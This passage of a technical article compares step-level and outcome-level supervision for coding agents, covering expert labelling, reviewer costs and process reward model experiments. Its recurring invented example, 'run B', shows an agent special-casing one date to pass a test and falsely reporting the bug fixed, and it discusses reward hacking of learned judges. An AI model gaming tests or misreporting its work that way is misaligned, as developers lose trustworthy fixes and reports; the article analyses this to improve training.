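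Maintenance problems take the longest to surface, sometimes weeks or months, and Böckeler writes that her 20-plus years of experience mattered most for these problems. She usually only had to pay attention to catch a misunderstood requirement. She caught the wrong diagnosis quickly because she had seen the same Docker problem many times before.

This is one person's selection of examples from early 2025, so it can't show how common each misstep is now. At least some of them seem to persist. In the 2026 survey, 41% of developers said they often encountered over-engineered solutions, and 65% had noticed code becoming more complex, bloated or hard to maintain over time.

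### Why feedback stays short

Böckeler could explain in detail what each agent had done wrong, but people rarely write such explanations to the agent itself. In *Feedback by Design*, Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people about how they respond when they are dissatisfied with a chat assistant. Eleven had experience with complex tasks, which for some included coding.

The interviewees mostly reacted to the latest reply and wrote just enough to get the task moving again. Many repeated or rephrased the request. Others wrote comments such as "Improve the flow", started a new chat, or finished the job themselves. Education research distinguishes feedback on a task, such as whether an answer is correct, from feedback on the process used to reach it. Nearly all the interviewees' feedback was about the task.

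Sharma and colleagues trace this to four barriers, each involving both the assistant and the user. The assistant loses track of the goal, and the user gives up trying to correct it. It makes things up, and the user gets tired of checking. It seldom asks what a vague comment means, and the user struggles to put the problem into words. It does too little or too much, and the user's response isn't detailed enough to correct it. Several interviewees said they could recognize a bad answer but found it hard to explain why it was bad. With a coding agent, the user might have to follow dozens of steps before they could explain what went wrong.

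The researchers then tested whether a different interface would help. Twenty people each completed one writing task with ChatGPT and another with FeedbackGPT, a modified version that let them comment on particular passages, compare answers side by side, and open a panel where the model asked questions to sharpen their feedback. The average share of feedback messages that referred to the goal rose from 32% to 58%, and the share that said specifically what to change rose from 66% to 91%. Clarity did not improve by a statistically significant amount. Participants rated the finished texts about the same with both systems, and nine of the 20 still felt that the burden of giving the right feedback was on them.

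The same people therefore gave much more useful feedback when the interface made it easier. If users don't comment on process in ordinary conversations, that is weak evidence that they have no opinion about it. A coding tool could let developers comment on individual steps of a run, although an experiment with writing tasks can't show whether they would use this feature.

### How experts label steps

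Researchers who want every step judged can't rely on users to volunteer judgments. For *AgentProcessBench*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) had experts label 8,509 steps in 1,000 runs by five models. The tasks were answering questions from Wikipedia, researching on the web, calling software tools and serving customers. None were repository tasks like those in SWE-bench Verified, but the labelling method would work in much the same way for coding agents.

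A step is one message from the agent, together with any tool calls it contains. User messages and tool results serve only as evidence. Each step gets one of three labels:

- +1 if it is correct and clearly advances the task, for example by reading a tool's output correctly or repairing an earlier mistake
- 0 if it is reasonable but has little or unclear effect, such as opening a valid web address that returns an error
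- −1 if it is wrong or harmful, which includes inventing evidence, breaking a stated policy and repeating a failed action without changing the approach

The middle label lets an agent explore without being penalized. An agent in an unfamiliar environment has to try things, and if the only labels were right and wrong, every search that found nothing would count against it.

Fan and colleagues also give −1 to every later step that depends on a mistake, until the agent corrects the mistake or moves on to something unrelated. If an agent misreads the request at step 2 of 10 and then competently carries out the wrong plan, it gets one +1 followed by nine −1s. This rule stops the agent from getting credit for careful work on the wrong plan. But the labels are misleading as feedback, because eight of the nine −1s go to steps whose only fault is that they depend on step 2, which is the step a developer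 needs to know about to correct the agent.

Fan and colleagues also instructed model judges to assess each step using only the information available at that point. Under this rule, tracing the leap-day error to its source would get +1 even if the agent got lost soon after. The advantage-based score described earlier gave the same step −0.2 because it measured the effect on the current agent's chance of passing.

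Run B shows that annotators still need a lot of judgement to apply the scale. The agent's first edit, to the parser's error handling, could be a 0 as a first attempt or a −1 because no evidence pointed there. The second guess is more clearly a −1, and undoing it might be a +1 as a correction. An annotator who knows only the supplied test could give the special case +1, while one who has found the faulty leap-year rule would give both the special case and the final report −1. An annotator more or less has to solve the task to label the run properly.

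### How well the experts agree

Fan and colleagues recruited annotators with at least an undergraduate degree in computer science and a year's experience with language models. All of them completed a tutorial and passed a test. Two people labelled each run independently and then settled their differences by discussion. Before the discussion they agreed on 89.1% of steps, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.767. For two annotators, kappa is

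$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if both annotators had kept their label proportions but assigned the labels at random. The two published figures imply a $p_e$ of about 0.53, so the annotators would have agreed on just over half of the steps by chance.

That is good agreement for a task this subjective, but it probably overstates how well experts can judge individual steps. Because errors spread, two annotators who both mark step 2 as a mistake will often agree on the next eight labels automatically. Neutral steps are also rare (about 5% of the final labels are 0, going by the averages for each group of runs), so annotators could disagree about most of them without lowering the overall figure much. The neutral label would probably matter more in a repository, where coding agents do a lot of searching and reading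 whose value is hard to judge.

The annotators saw official solutions and labels suggested by three language models, because people in pilot studies had struggled to label the harder runs consistently. To test whether the suggestions had biased the annotators, Fan and colleagues had a separate group relabel 100 runs without the models' labels. The new labels matched the originals on 84.06% of steps, five points below the original annotators' agreement with each other. The researchers take this as a sign that the suggestions mainly made the work easier, but one would also expect such a drop if the suggestions had biased both original annotators towards the same answers. The bias can't have been overwhelming, though, since the final labels matched each model's suggestions only 67–72% of the time.

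The labels confirm that the quality of individual steps often doesn't match the result of the run. Depending on the benchmark, 4–14% of steps in successful runs were wrong, and 25–64% of steps in failed runs were right.

### Engineers paid to review runs

Job advertisements give an idea of what this work would cost for coding agents. Mercor, which recruits experts to produce and check training data, offers developers in the United States $70 to $90 an hour to review recorded coding sessions for an AI lab (*AI Developer Trace Task Auditor*). The reviewers judge correctness, reasoning and "workflow soundness", and write feedback based on a rubric.

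Suppose each step takes a reviewer one minute and two people review every run. A run of 100 steps then takes 200 minutes of review, which costs about $270 at $80 an hour. A thousand such runs would cost about $270,000, before any time spent settling disagreements. The one-minute figure is an assumption, and a reviewer who had to find the bug first would need longer. Labs do buy expert work on a large scale. According to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, although that covers many professions besides software.

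An engineer who does such work for the AI company xAI describes it in *xAI Human Data*, a page in an online portfolio. The engineer ranks outputs from different models and writes short justifications, using the prompts, code changes, records of the runs and test results as evidence. The criteria are correctness, maintainability, performance, security, test coverage, fit with the task and whether the code would be plausible in production. Nearly all of these concern the code, so the engineer may read the records of the runs mainly to judge the result.

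Mercor's *Software Engineering Expert* has a similar emphasis. Its reviewers check whether the code's complexity is justified and whether each test exercises the behaviour it is meant to cover. Tests can't easily check either point, but a reviewer could check both without seeing the run.

In a now-closed job listing, *Software Engineer (Trajectory)*, Mercor sought engineers to annotate runs on tasks like those in SWE-bench and reconstruct the reasoning behind them, because the reasoning of closed models is hidden. An engineer's account of why each action would make sense may be good training material, but it isn't evidence of how the model chose the action.

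These descriptions show what labs will pay reviewers to look for, but not what reviewers write or whether two reviewers would write the same thing about the same run.

### A review sheet for run B

The following invented sheet shows comments that an experienced programmer might write after reading run B, in which the agent guessed twice, special-cased 29 February 2024 and reported the bug as fixed. The label after each comment shows whether it requires an expert or could come from a simple rule applied to the record.

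| Aspect | Evaluative comment | Directive comment |
|---|---|---|
| Problem-solving | "You made one date work and left the leap-year rule broken." (expert) | "Follow the error into the leap-year helper and correct the condition there." (expert) |
| Test planning | "The supplied test can't tell a repaired rule from a special case." (expert) | "Test 2000 and 2028, which are leap years, and 1900 and 2023, which are not." (expert) |
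| Debugging | "Your second edit was another guess. Nothing in the first failure pointed to it." (expert) | "Reproduce the reported error before you edit anything." (rule) |
| Tool choice | "You started editing without searching the code once." (rule) | "Search for the text of the error message before you choose a file to edit." (rule) |
| Final report | "'Fixed' is wrong, because other leap days still fail." (expert) | "List the tests you ran and say whether you ran the whole suite." (rule) |

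The four rule-based comments require only the order of the agent's actions or a standard template for its report. A program can check whether any command reproduced the error before the first edit, or whether the agent used the search tool. These checks don't require information about dates or leap years, and the program could send the same comments about thousands of other runs. Valente's instruction to read every file before changing it was this kind of comment.

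Such rules also raise false alarms. A programmer who saw the misplaced "and" immediately would break two of them while doing nothing wrong. Someone has to decide when a rule applies, which can take as much expertise as writing the comment by hand.

The six expert comments depend on knowing what is wrong with the code or why an edit didn't follow from the evidence. "Expert" refers to the knowledge a comment requires, so a language model could also write these comments if it understood the bug well enough. An attentive reader with no programming experience might suggest trying 2028, but would be unlikely to find the faulty condition in the helper.

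The agent in run B could also follow every rule on the sheet and still produce a bad fix. It could reproduce the error, search for the error message, add the same special case, and truthfully report that it had run one test. The comment about the helper would be much harder to satisfy that way, but whoever wrote that comment would have had to find the bug first.

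## Experiments with trained judges: scoring steps or scoring results

Having engineers review every run would cost too much for most training, so researchers have people label some solutions and train a model to judge the rest. They can also train the judge on final results alone, without human labelling if a program can check those results. Experiments comparing the two approaches began in mathematics, where solutions are short and answers are easy to check, and later moved to agents that use tools.

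### Word problems: similar answers, different reasoning

In 2022, Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind ran the first thorough comparison on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. They measured final-answer error, which is the share of problems with a wrong answer, and reasoning error, which is the share of correctly answered problems in which human raters found at least one wrong step in the written solution.

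One version of the model learned to imitate solutions written by people, which gave it feedback on every step. Another learned only from whether its own final answers were right. Each version generated 96 solutions per problem, and either a majority vote or a trained judge picked one.

| What the model learned from | How one solution was picked | Final-answer error | Reasoning error |
|---|---|---|---|
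| Human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Final answers | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human solutions | Process reward model (steps) | 14.1% | 3.5% |

The two kinds of training produced almost equally accurate final answers, and learning from answers needed only one to four tokens of labelling per problem instead of hundreds. However, the model that learned from answers reasoned clearly worse. In one case it correctly worked out how many face masks someone uses in two days, but wrote that "there are 2 days in a day". The reasoning figures are rough because the raters often disagreed. The 19.8% error rate would be 7.9% if an error counted only when both raters saw it, and 31.7% if one rater was enough.

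Uesato and colleagues got similar results when they trained the solver against each judge. The outcome reward model had learned to predict whether the final answer was right, and the process reward model had learned from human labels that marked the first major mistake in each of 1,560 solutions. Final-answer error was 12.7% with the outcome reward model and 12.9% with the process reward model, and reasoning error was 3.4% and 3.8%, respectively. The comparison isn't clean, because they had so few step labels that they started the process reward model from the outcome reward model's weights.

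They also found that the outcome reward model had learned to judge steps. Its predictions matched the human step labels 85% of the time, but matched the final-answer labels used to train it only 77% of the time. They think this is because recognizing a wrong step is easier than working out the answer. The finding fits the theoretical result that outcomes can contain enough information to recover step rewards. It also explains why training against this reward model, instead of directly against the answers, cut reasoning error from 12.4% to 5.5% in a model trained without step labels.

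Uesato and colleagues warn that mathematics may be unusual because a wrong step seldom leads to the right answer. In other fields, bad behaviour can help produce a highly rated result, as run B's special case did.

### Lightman et al.: 800,000 labelled steps

A year later, *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) repeated the comparison at OpenAI with a stronger model, harder problems and far more labels. People labelled 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions to problems from MATH, a set of competition problems. They marked each step as positive, neutral or negative, and stopped at the first negative one. The step labels therefore give the same information as a final grade when a solution is correct, and add only the location of the first mistake when it is wrong.

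The researchers mostly showed the labelers solutions that had a wrong final answer but a high score from the current process reward model. The model had to be mistaken about at least one step in each solution, so the labels were especially informative. A later simulation suggested that this made each label about 2.6 times as useful as a label on a random solution.

Both judges started from GPT-4. To test them, Lightman and colleagues had each judge pick the best of many solutions to the same problem and checked the final answer of its pick. The process reward model scored a solution by multiplying the probabilities that each step was correct:

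$$\text{score} = \prod_{t} p_t$$

When step scores are multiplied together, ten steps at 0.95 each give a solution a score of 0.60. If one of them drops to 0.2, the score falls to 0.13, so a single doubtful step is enough to give the whole solution a low score.

The process reward model picked a correct solution for 78.2% of 500 test problems. The outcome reward model did only slightly better than a majority vote, and the gap between the two reward models widened with more candidate solutions. On more than 200 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, the process reward model got 72.9% right, the outcome reward model 63.8% and majority voting 61.3%.

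The outcome reward model's training set was about ten times larger than the process reward model's and consisted of random solutions, while the process reward model was trained mostly on convincing wrong ones. So Lightman and colleagues ran a smaller experiment in which the large process reward model replaced the human labelers. They trained three series of small judges on identical solutions. One series learned from the large model's verdict on each step, one from its verdict on the whole solution, and one from an automatic check of the final answer. The judges trained on step verdicts did best at every amount of data. Those trained on whole-solution verdicts came second, and those trained on answer checks came last.

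It is debatable which of the two weaker series fairly represents outcome supervision. An answer check accepts solutions that reach the right answer by luck, while the large judge rejects many of them. Lightman and colleagues consider the large judge the more relevant baseline, because lucky answers may be unusually common in MATH, but they invite readers to decide for themselves. For coding agents, the answer check seems the closer match, because developers mostly have tests to judge by, and run B passes them. Better tests would be closer to the large judge, and would provide part of the advantage of step labels without anyone having to label steps.

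Lightman and colleagues attribute the difference from the earlier DeepMind result to the amount of data. In their own experiment, a few step labels and many final answers also led to similar performance, and step labels did better only when there were more of them. They say this advantage comes from credit assignment. Most solutions to a hard problem contain a mistake, so learning where a solution went wrong is much more informative than learning only that it is wrong.

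The experiment only tested selection, since Lightman and colleagues never trained the model that wrote the solutions. They also graded the selected solutions by final answer, so the results don't show whether the reasoning was better too. An early phase of the labelling hints at a problem for training. Labellers rated alternative next steps, and the solution continued from one they had approved. Solutions often got stuck in long series of reasonable steps that made hardly any progress. Rewarding an agent only for sensible steps could encourage the same behaviour.

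### Step labels without people

Few groups could pay for hundreds of thousands of human labels. In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) replaced them with the restart method described earlier, using eight attempts from each step. A step's soft label is the share of those attempts that reached the right answer, and its hard label is 1 if any did and 0 otherwise.

They used hard labels for their judge, which beat an outcome reward model at picking the best of 256 solutions. When LLaMA2-70B wrote solutions to MATH problems, the judge's choices were correct 44.5% of the time, compared with 40.4% for the outcome reward model and 39.4% for majority voting. The judge also worked as a training reward, raising a Mistral-7B model's MATH score from 28.6% to 33.0% with rewards for each step. A reward only at the end raised the score to 31.3%.

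However, a hard label can count a bad step as good. If the model recovers from a bad step one time in ten, the chance that at least one of eight attempts succeeds is $1 - 0.9^8$, or 57%, so more than half of such steps would count as good.

In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) from Alibaba's Qwen team compared process reward models trained on step labels from three sources. They tested how well each model picked the best of eight solutions. They also used ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can find the first wrong step in a solution or recognize that there is none. The F1 score for ProcessBench is the harmonic mean of a model's accuracy on flawed and flawless solutions, so a model can't do well by approving everything.

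| Source of step labels | Training samples | Correct picks from eight | F1 for finding the first error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restarts | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1 |
| Another language model | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| People | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5 |

The two tests rank the judges in opposite orders. Zhang and colleagues explain that restarts measure how likely a step is to lead to the right answer, not whether the step is correct. A strong model may reach the right answer after a wrong step, and a weak one may fail after a right step. The selection test doesn't reveal this weakness because it checks only the final answer, so a judge isn't penalized for accepting bad reasoning that ends in a correct answer. Many of the process reward models they examined gave their lowest score to the step with the final answer, which suggests that these models had shifted toward judging results. The judges'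 selection scores also differ only slightly, and none of the three beat a majority vote (66.2%).

Zhang and colleagues combined two sources of labels by keeping only the solutions where restarts and the language model agreed on the location of the error. A judge trained on the remaining data, about 40% of the original, was about as good at finding errors as one trained on all of the language model's labels.

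Later work tried to reduce the noise or the effort involved. *SCAN* (2025) tries to correct noise in restart labels, while *StepWiser* (2025) trains a judge to reason about each step before giving a verdict. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) still names getting reliable step labels without exhaustive human annotation as the central challenge for this kind of judge.

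### DeepSeek's reasons for leaving process reward models out

The Chinese AI company DeepSeek tried process reward models while developing R1, a model trained to reason at length, and decided against them. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) lists three problems under the heading of unsuccessful attempts:

- In general reasoning, it is hard to define what counts as a single step.
- It is hard to tell whether an intermediate step is correct. Labels from models may not be good enough, and human labelling doesn't scale.
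- A learned judge inevitably leads to reward hacking, and retraining it takes extra computation and complicates the whole process.

DeepSeek says process reward models are good at reranking finished answers and guiding a search, but found that their benefit in large-scale reinforcement learning was small compared with the added computation. The paper gives no figures for these experiments, and DeepSeek cautions that its failures don't prove the approach can't work.

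Defining a step is much easier for coding agents than in a long stretch of reasoning, because a tool call with its result is a natural step. Judging the step is still hard, as the expert labelling showed. The objection about reward hacking also applies to learned judges of outcomes, and *DeepSeek-R1* rejects them for reasoning tasks for that reason. It relies instead on rules, such as comparing answers or running test cases. For general helpfulness, where no rule was available, DeepSeek used learned judges, but only in the last 400 of the 1,700 training steps in the final stage, because longer use could lead to reward hacking.

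R1-Zero, a version trained only with rule-based rewards for correct results and the right output format, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. Its solutions also came to include more checking and reconsidering of earlier steps, although neither was rewarded directly. Outcome supervision can therefore improve the way a model works when careful work is the best route to a correct answer, which it is not in Run B.

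### Choosing among tool-using attempts

A wrong line usually ruins a proof, but an agent can notice a bad search and try another, so a judge should combine its step scores differently for agents than for mathematics. *ToolComp* (Nath, Raja and colleagues, 2025) found that how the step scores were combined made a large difference. Its benchmark has 485 questions that require several dependent tool calls, for example to a search engine, a calculator or Python.

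In one experiment, a process reward model, which scores steps, and an outcome reward model, which scores results, each picked the best of 30 attempts at each question. Both were trained from Llama-3.1-8B. When Llama without fine-tuning made the attempts, the process reward model's picks were right 42.65% of the time and the outcome reward model's 23.89%. When a fine-tuned version made them, the process reward model reached 60.25%, about 11 points ahead of the outcome reward model. It led whether the judges were trained on 10%, 25%, 50% or all of the data. More data helped most with attempts by the model without fine-tuning, where a judge has to find a few good runs among many bad ones.

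The 60.25% depends on taking the highest step score in an attempt as its overall score:

| How step scores were combined | Correct picks |
|---|---|
| Highest | 60.25% |
| Average | 25.74% |
| Lowest | 23.68% |
| Product | 23.06% |

The process reward model would have done much worse than the outcome reward model with any of the other three rules, including the product, which had worked in mathematics. Nath and colleagues explain that the lowest score and the average penalise an attempt for mistakes the agent later corrected, and that the product favours short attempts. The highest score avoids both problems. It also tends to come from a late step, and scores from late steps are a better sign of success.

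Judging an attempt by its highest step score ignores nearly everything else about how the agent worked. Suppose one attempt has step scores of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9, and another has 0.8 three times. The first attempt would rank higher, even though it began with two bad steps. This may be the right choice for someone who only wants a correct answer, but it is a poor measure of process. Nath and colleagues compared the four rules for combining step scores, and four ways of dividing and labelling steps, on the benchmark itself. Their headline figure comes from the best combination, while the outcome reward model gives only one score and so offered no such choice. The true advantage is therefore probably smaller than 11 points.

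In the comparison of labelling methods, the judge's picks were right 60.25% of the time when it learned from whole steps including the tool's output, and 55.43% without the output. Splitting each step into a thought, a choice of tool and an input reduced this to 49.48%, even with the output. A judge of coding agents should probably see what each command returned, and may not benefit from scoring every sentence separately.

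All the training labels were synthetic. Llama-3.1-8B generated the steps, and GPT-4o judged them and rewrote the ones it considered wrong. GPT-4o answered only about 58% of the benchmark's questions correctly. When asked to choose between a faulty step and a human correction, it scored 71–73%, with ties counting as half. Nath and colleagues expect human labels to improve the judges, but they didn't test this. Like Lightman and colleagues, they left training the agent for later work.

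### SWE-RM: a judge that reads the run but predicts the result

For repository tasks, Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-RM*, built a judge that reads everything an agent did, including its tool calls and their results, and then answers yes or no to one question: did the run resolve the issue? The score comes from the log-probabilities $l_y$ and $l_n$ that the model assigns to the two answers:

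$$r = \frac{e^{l_y}}{e^{l_y} + e^{l_n}}$$

SWE-RM's training labels come from running tests on the final code, so it is an outcome reward model, even though its input includes the process. It can use the process as evidence, for example by lowering its score when the agent never ran anything, but its training labels don't distinguish a well-made solution from a lucky one if both pass.

When picking from 32 runs per task on SWE-bench Verified, the judge raised the share of resolved issues from 51.6% to 62.0% for Qwen3-Coder-Flash and from 67.0% to 74.6% for the larger Qwen3-Coder-Max. Reading whole runs was important. A judge limited to 32,000 tokens could score only 12.5% of the runs and reached 67.4% with the larger model, while one with room for 256,000 tokens could score all of them and reached 74.4%. Judges trained on fewer than 5,000 runs sometimes made worse picks when they had more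 candidates, because a single wrong run with a mistakenly high score is enough to spoil the choice.

Two early versions of the judge, A and B, improved selection by 4.7 and 4.5 percentage points respectively, so a developer who tested only selection would consider them equal. But when they were used as rewards in reinforcement learning, training with judge A steadily improved the agent, while training with judge B became unstable and collapsed.

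Shum and colleagues trace this to two properties that selection hardly measures. One is how well a judge separates good runs from bad ones across the whole range. They measure this by AUC, the probability that a random resolved run scores higher than a random unresolved one, and judge A's was higher by 0.095. The other is calibration, meaning that of the runs with a score near 0.9, about 90% should really be resolved. To measure it, they sort runs into groups by score and compute the expected calibration error:

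$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\,\text{share resolved}_b - \text{mean score}_b\,\bigr|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of runs in group $b$ and $N$ the total. Judge A's error was about a third of judge B's.

An invented example shows why selection can miss the difference. Two judges score the same four attempts at a task, and the GRPO formula turns the scores into advantages:

| Attempt | Score from a reliable judge | Advantage | Score from an unreliable judge | Advantage |
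|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes | 0.9 | +1.13 | 0.9 | +1.27 |
| Passes | 0.8 | +0.85 | 0.3 | −1.50 |
| Fails | 0.2 | −0.85 | 0.7 | +0.35 |
| Fails | 0.1 | −1.13 | 0.6 | −0.12 |

Both judges pick the first attempt, which is correct. But selection uses only the top score, while training uses all of them, so training with the unreliable judge would make the second passing attempt much less likely and one of the failures more likely.

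The example only involves ranking. It is less clear whether calibration matters separately, because judge A was better on both measures and the experiment didn't isolate their effects. If a judge scored every attempt at a task 0.2 too high, it would be poorly calibrated, but the advantages would stay the same because GRPO subtracts the group average. Calibration should matter more when a developer combines the judge with another reward, since the size of the judge's scores then affects the balance between the two.

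Shum and colleagues did combine SWE-RM with tests, using this reward:

$$R = \begin{cases} 1 + r & \text{if the tests pass} \\ -0.5 + r & \text{if the run is unfinished} \\ r & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Because $r$ lies between 0 and 1, a failing run can't outscore a passing one, and the judge mainly ranks runs with the same test result. An agent trained this way solved 54.8% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 51.8% for one trained on tests alone. An agent trained on the judge's scores alone improved quickly at first and then fell behind, probably because of errors in those scores.

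A difference of 3 points is only 15 tasks, but the combined reward also scored higher on four other software benchmarks. On Terminal-Bench, for example, agents scored 32.5% with the combination, 31.3% with the judge alone, 30.0% with tests alone, and 15.0% with a poorly calibrated judge. Compared with tests alone, the poorly calibrated judge lowered the score by 15 points, while the good judge raised it by at most 2.5. SWE-RM's score predicts the result, so the gain isn't evidence that rewarding good process helps. SWE-RM may help mainly by compensating for tests that are too strict or incomplete.

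### Learning to judge steps from results alone

SWE-RM gives a verdict without reasons. Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, studied a judge that has to explain itself first. In their method, TIPS, a language model reads a solution, reasons about it in writing, labels each step as valid or not, and then predicts whether the whole solution is correct. Its reward is 1 if that last prediction is right and 0 otherwise, regardless of the step labels.

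The step labels still improved. Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a small open-weight model, went from an F1 of 60.3 to 85.2 on ProcessBench after training on only 3,200 solutions with known results. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, used as judges without special training, scored about 79. Zhang and colleagues' process reward model, trained on human labels, scored 56.5, but it started from an older model, so the difference isn't all due to the method. In a fairer comparison, with both methods starting from Qwen3-4B-Instruct, TIPS reached 77.7 and the restart-based method from *SCAN* reached 61.7.

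When the verdict is right, training reinforces the whole response, including the written reasoning and the step labels. If checking the steps makes the verdict more accurate, responses that check them properly are reinforced more often, and the model produces more of them. The gain depends on the written reasoning. When Fan and colleagues had the model output labels without reasoning, F1 rose by 0.7 points, compared with 13.9 points with it.

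They also derive a condition for when this should work. Let $D$ be the true result, $Y$ the true step labels, $Z$ the judge's written reasoning, and $R$ what the model has already extracted from the solution before it starts to reason. Then

$$I(Z; Y \mid R) \ge H(D \mid R) - H_b(P_e) - H(D \mid Y, R)$$

The left side is how much information, in bits, the reasoning provides about the step labels. $H(D \mid R)$ is the uncertainty about the result before reasoning, and $H_b(P_e)$ is the uncertainty corresponding to the judge's error rate $P_e$. The last term is the uncertainty about the result that would remain even if someone knew the correct label of every step.

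Suppose the result is initially as uncertain as a coin toss (1 bit), and the judge is wrong 10% of the time, which leaves about 0.47 bits of uncertainty. In mathematics, the step labels nearly determine the result, so the last term is close to 0 and the reasoning must contain at least 0.53 bits of information about the steps. If the step labels instead left 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the result, this minimum would fall to 0.06 bits. The reasoning might still contain more, but the judge's accuracy would no longer prove it.

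Training that improves a judge's verdicts doesn't always improve its step labels in practice either. When Fan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, its verdicts improved quickly, but its F1 for locating errors peaked early and then declined. They think it learned a shortcut for predicting that a solution was wrong without locating the error. A version of the model that had already learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1 improved at both. Selection accuracy again showed little of the improvement. The trained Qwen3-4B-Thinking judge became much better at finding errors, but it picked the right solution from eight 73.3% of the time, compared with 72.8% before training.

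### Why agent failures are harder to locate

Fan and colleagues also tested the judges on AgentProcessBench, the set of expert-labelled agent runs, measuring how often they found the first wrong step. The table shows the change in percentage points for each type of task, followed by average accuracy before and after training.

| Judge | Wikipedia questions | Web research | Tool calls | Customer service | Average accuracy |
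|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | +0.8 | +2.4 | +0.8 | +6.0 | 42.5% → 45.0% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | +0.8 | +7.6 | +6.4 | +6.8 | 43.7% → 49.1% |
| Qwen3-8B-Thinking | −3.2 | +17.2 | +1.6 | +2.4 | 41.5% → 46.0% |

Every judge improved on average, but by much less than in mathematics, and one got worse at the Wikipedia questions. Even the best judge found the first error in fewer than half of the runs. These gains are in accuracy and those on ProcessBench are in F1, so they aren't directly comparable, but Fan and colleagues found the same weakness when they compared how much each gain in verdicts improved the step labels. None of these tasks involved fixing a repository, so how well the method would work on coding runs is unknown.

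They attribute the difference to a looser connection between steps and results. An agent can fail without taking an invalid step, by leaving something out, stopping with too little evidence, or spending its effort on fruitless searches.

Suppose an agent working on the leap-day bug corrects the rule in the helper, confirms that "2024-02-29" now parses, and reports the bug as fixed. Elsewhere in the program, a calendar module had compensated for the old mistake by adding the missing day itself, and now it adds the day twice. The agent's edit was right, its check was sensible, and its report was truthful about what it had seen. Its mistake was not running the whole test suite, which would have revealed the problem, so the mistake doesn't appear as a step in the record.

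A reviewer asked to mark the first wrong step might choose the final report, because the agent should have run the test suite before writing it. Another might choose the edit, because the agent should first have looked for code that relied on the helper. A judge trained on results could correctly predict failure by noticing that the suite never ran, and it would get the full reward whichever step it marked, if any. This is less of a problem in mathematics, because a missing case or an unjustified leap usually makes some later line wrong.

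Agents also recover from mistakes, and experts found wrong steps even in successful runs. A judge could report every error accurately and still be unsure about the result, so rewarding it for predicting the result does less to encourage accurate reports.

A rubric for the whole run avoids part of this difficulty. An agent's run can fail the criterion "runs the whole suite" in the invented leap-day rubric without anyone deciding which step was at fault. But someone has to think of the criterion beforehand, and a training algorithm can't determine from the resulting score which of the agent's actions to change.

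## Reinforcement learning experiments: adding process scores to test results

An agent can learn to exploit a judge's mistakes during training, so researchers usually combine the judge's process scores with test results or another measure of the outcome. They then have to decide which to follow when the two disagree. With the same judge, one way of combining them can improve an agent while another leaves it worse than if it had been trained on results alone.

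### A rubric for every issue

In *SWE-TRACE*, a language model writes a rubric for each issue after reading the issue, the repository and its tests. The rubric can cover which files and functions the agent should work on, what kind of change it should make, whether it avoids repeating useless checks, and whether it stays within a reasonable number of steps. A judge then reads the finished run and gives it a process score $s$ between 0 and 1.

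The judge learned from pairs of runs on the same issue. In some pairs, one run had passed the tests and the other had failed. In others, both runs were plausible and a larger model, MiniMax 2.5, preferred one of them under the rubric. Training minimized

$$-\log \sigma(s^+ - s^-)$$

where $s^+$ is the judge's score for the preferred run, $s^-$ is its score for the other, and $\sigma$ is a function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The loss shrinks as the judge scores the preferred run further above the other one. Pairs of the first type teach the judge to predict test results, so its process score is partly a guess about the outcome.

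The reward combines the score with the test result:

$$R = \begin{cases} (1-g)\,s & \text{if the tests fail} \\ g + (1-g)\,s & \text{if the tests pass} \end{cases}$$

The constant $g$ must lie between 1/2 and 1. With $g = 0.7$, failing runs score between 0 and 0.3 and passing runs score between 0.7 and 1, so every passing run outscores every failing run by at least 0.4. In general, the gap is at least $2g - 1$.

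Suppose four runs on one issue all pass, and the judge gives them different process scores:

| Process score | Reward from tests alone | Advantage | Combined reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 0 | 0.97 | +1.4 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 0 | 0.88 | +0.2 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.85 | −0.2 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0 | 0.76 | −1.4 |

The agent learns nothing from this group if the reward uses tests alone. The combined reward has a mean of 0.865 and a standard deviation of 0.075 across the group. The best-rated run scores 0.105 above the mean, so its advantage is 0.105/0.075, or 1.4.

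GRPO's formula cancels $g$, so its value makes no difference here, just as it made no difference earlier whether a tenth or a twentieth of the process score was added. The formula also cancels the spread of the judge's scores. If the judge had given these runs 0.585, 0.555, 0.545 and 0.515, the advantages would again be 1.4, 0.2, −0.2 and −1.4. A judge that gives the runs nearly equal scores therefore influences training as much as one that gives them very different scores, even if the small differences are only noise.

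In a mixed group, $g$ does limit the judge's influence. For example, a group might have two passing runs with process scores of 0.9 and 0.2, and two failing runs with the same scores. Tests alone would give each passing run an advantage of +1 and each failing run −1. With $g = 0.7$, the passing runs get +1.25 and +0.67, and the failing runs get −0.67 and −1.25. With $g = 0.9$, all four advantages are within 0.1 of the values from tests alone.

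The guaranteed gap applies to rewards within a group, and it doesn't ensure that training strengthens every passing run. The last run in the table passed with a low rating, and training would make its steps less likely. That is the intended effect if the run is run B of the leap-day example, but it discourages good work if the agent worked well in a way the rubric didn't allow for. In a group of four failures, the best-rated one would get a positive advantage.

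### What the rubric reward added

*SWE-TRACE* includes an experiment that isolates the reward. Two copies of the same fine-tuned model went through reinforcement learning, one with tests alone and one with the combined reward. The table shows the share of SWE-bench Verified issues that each solved:
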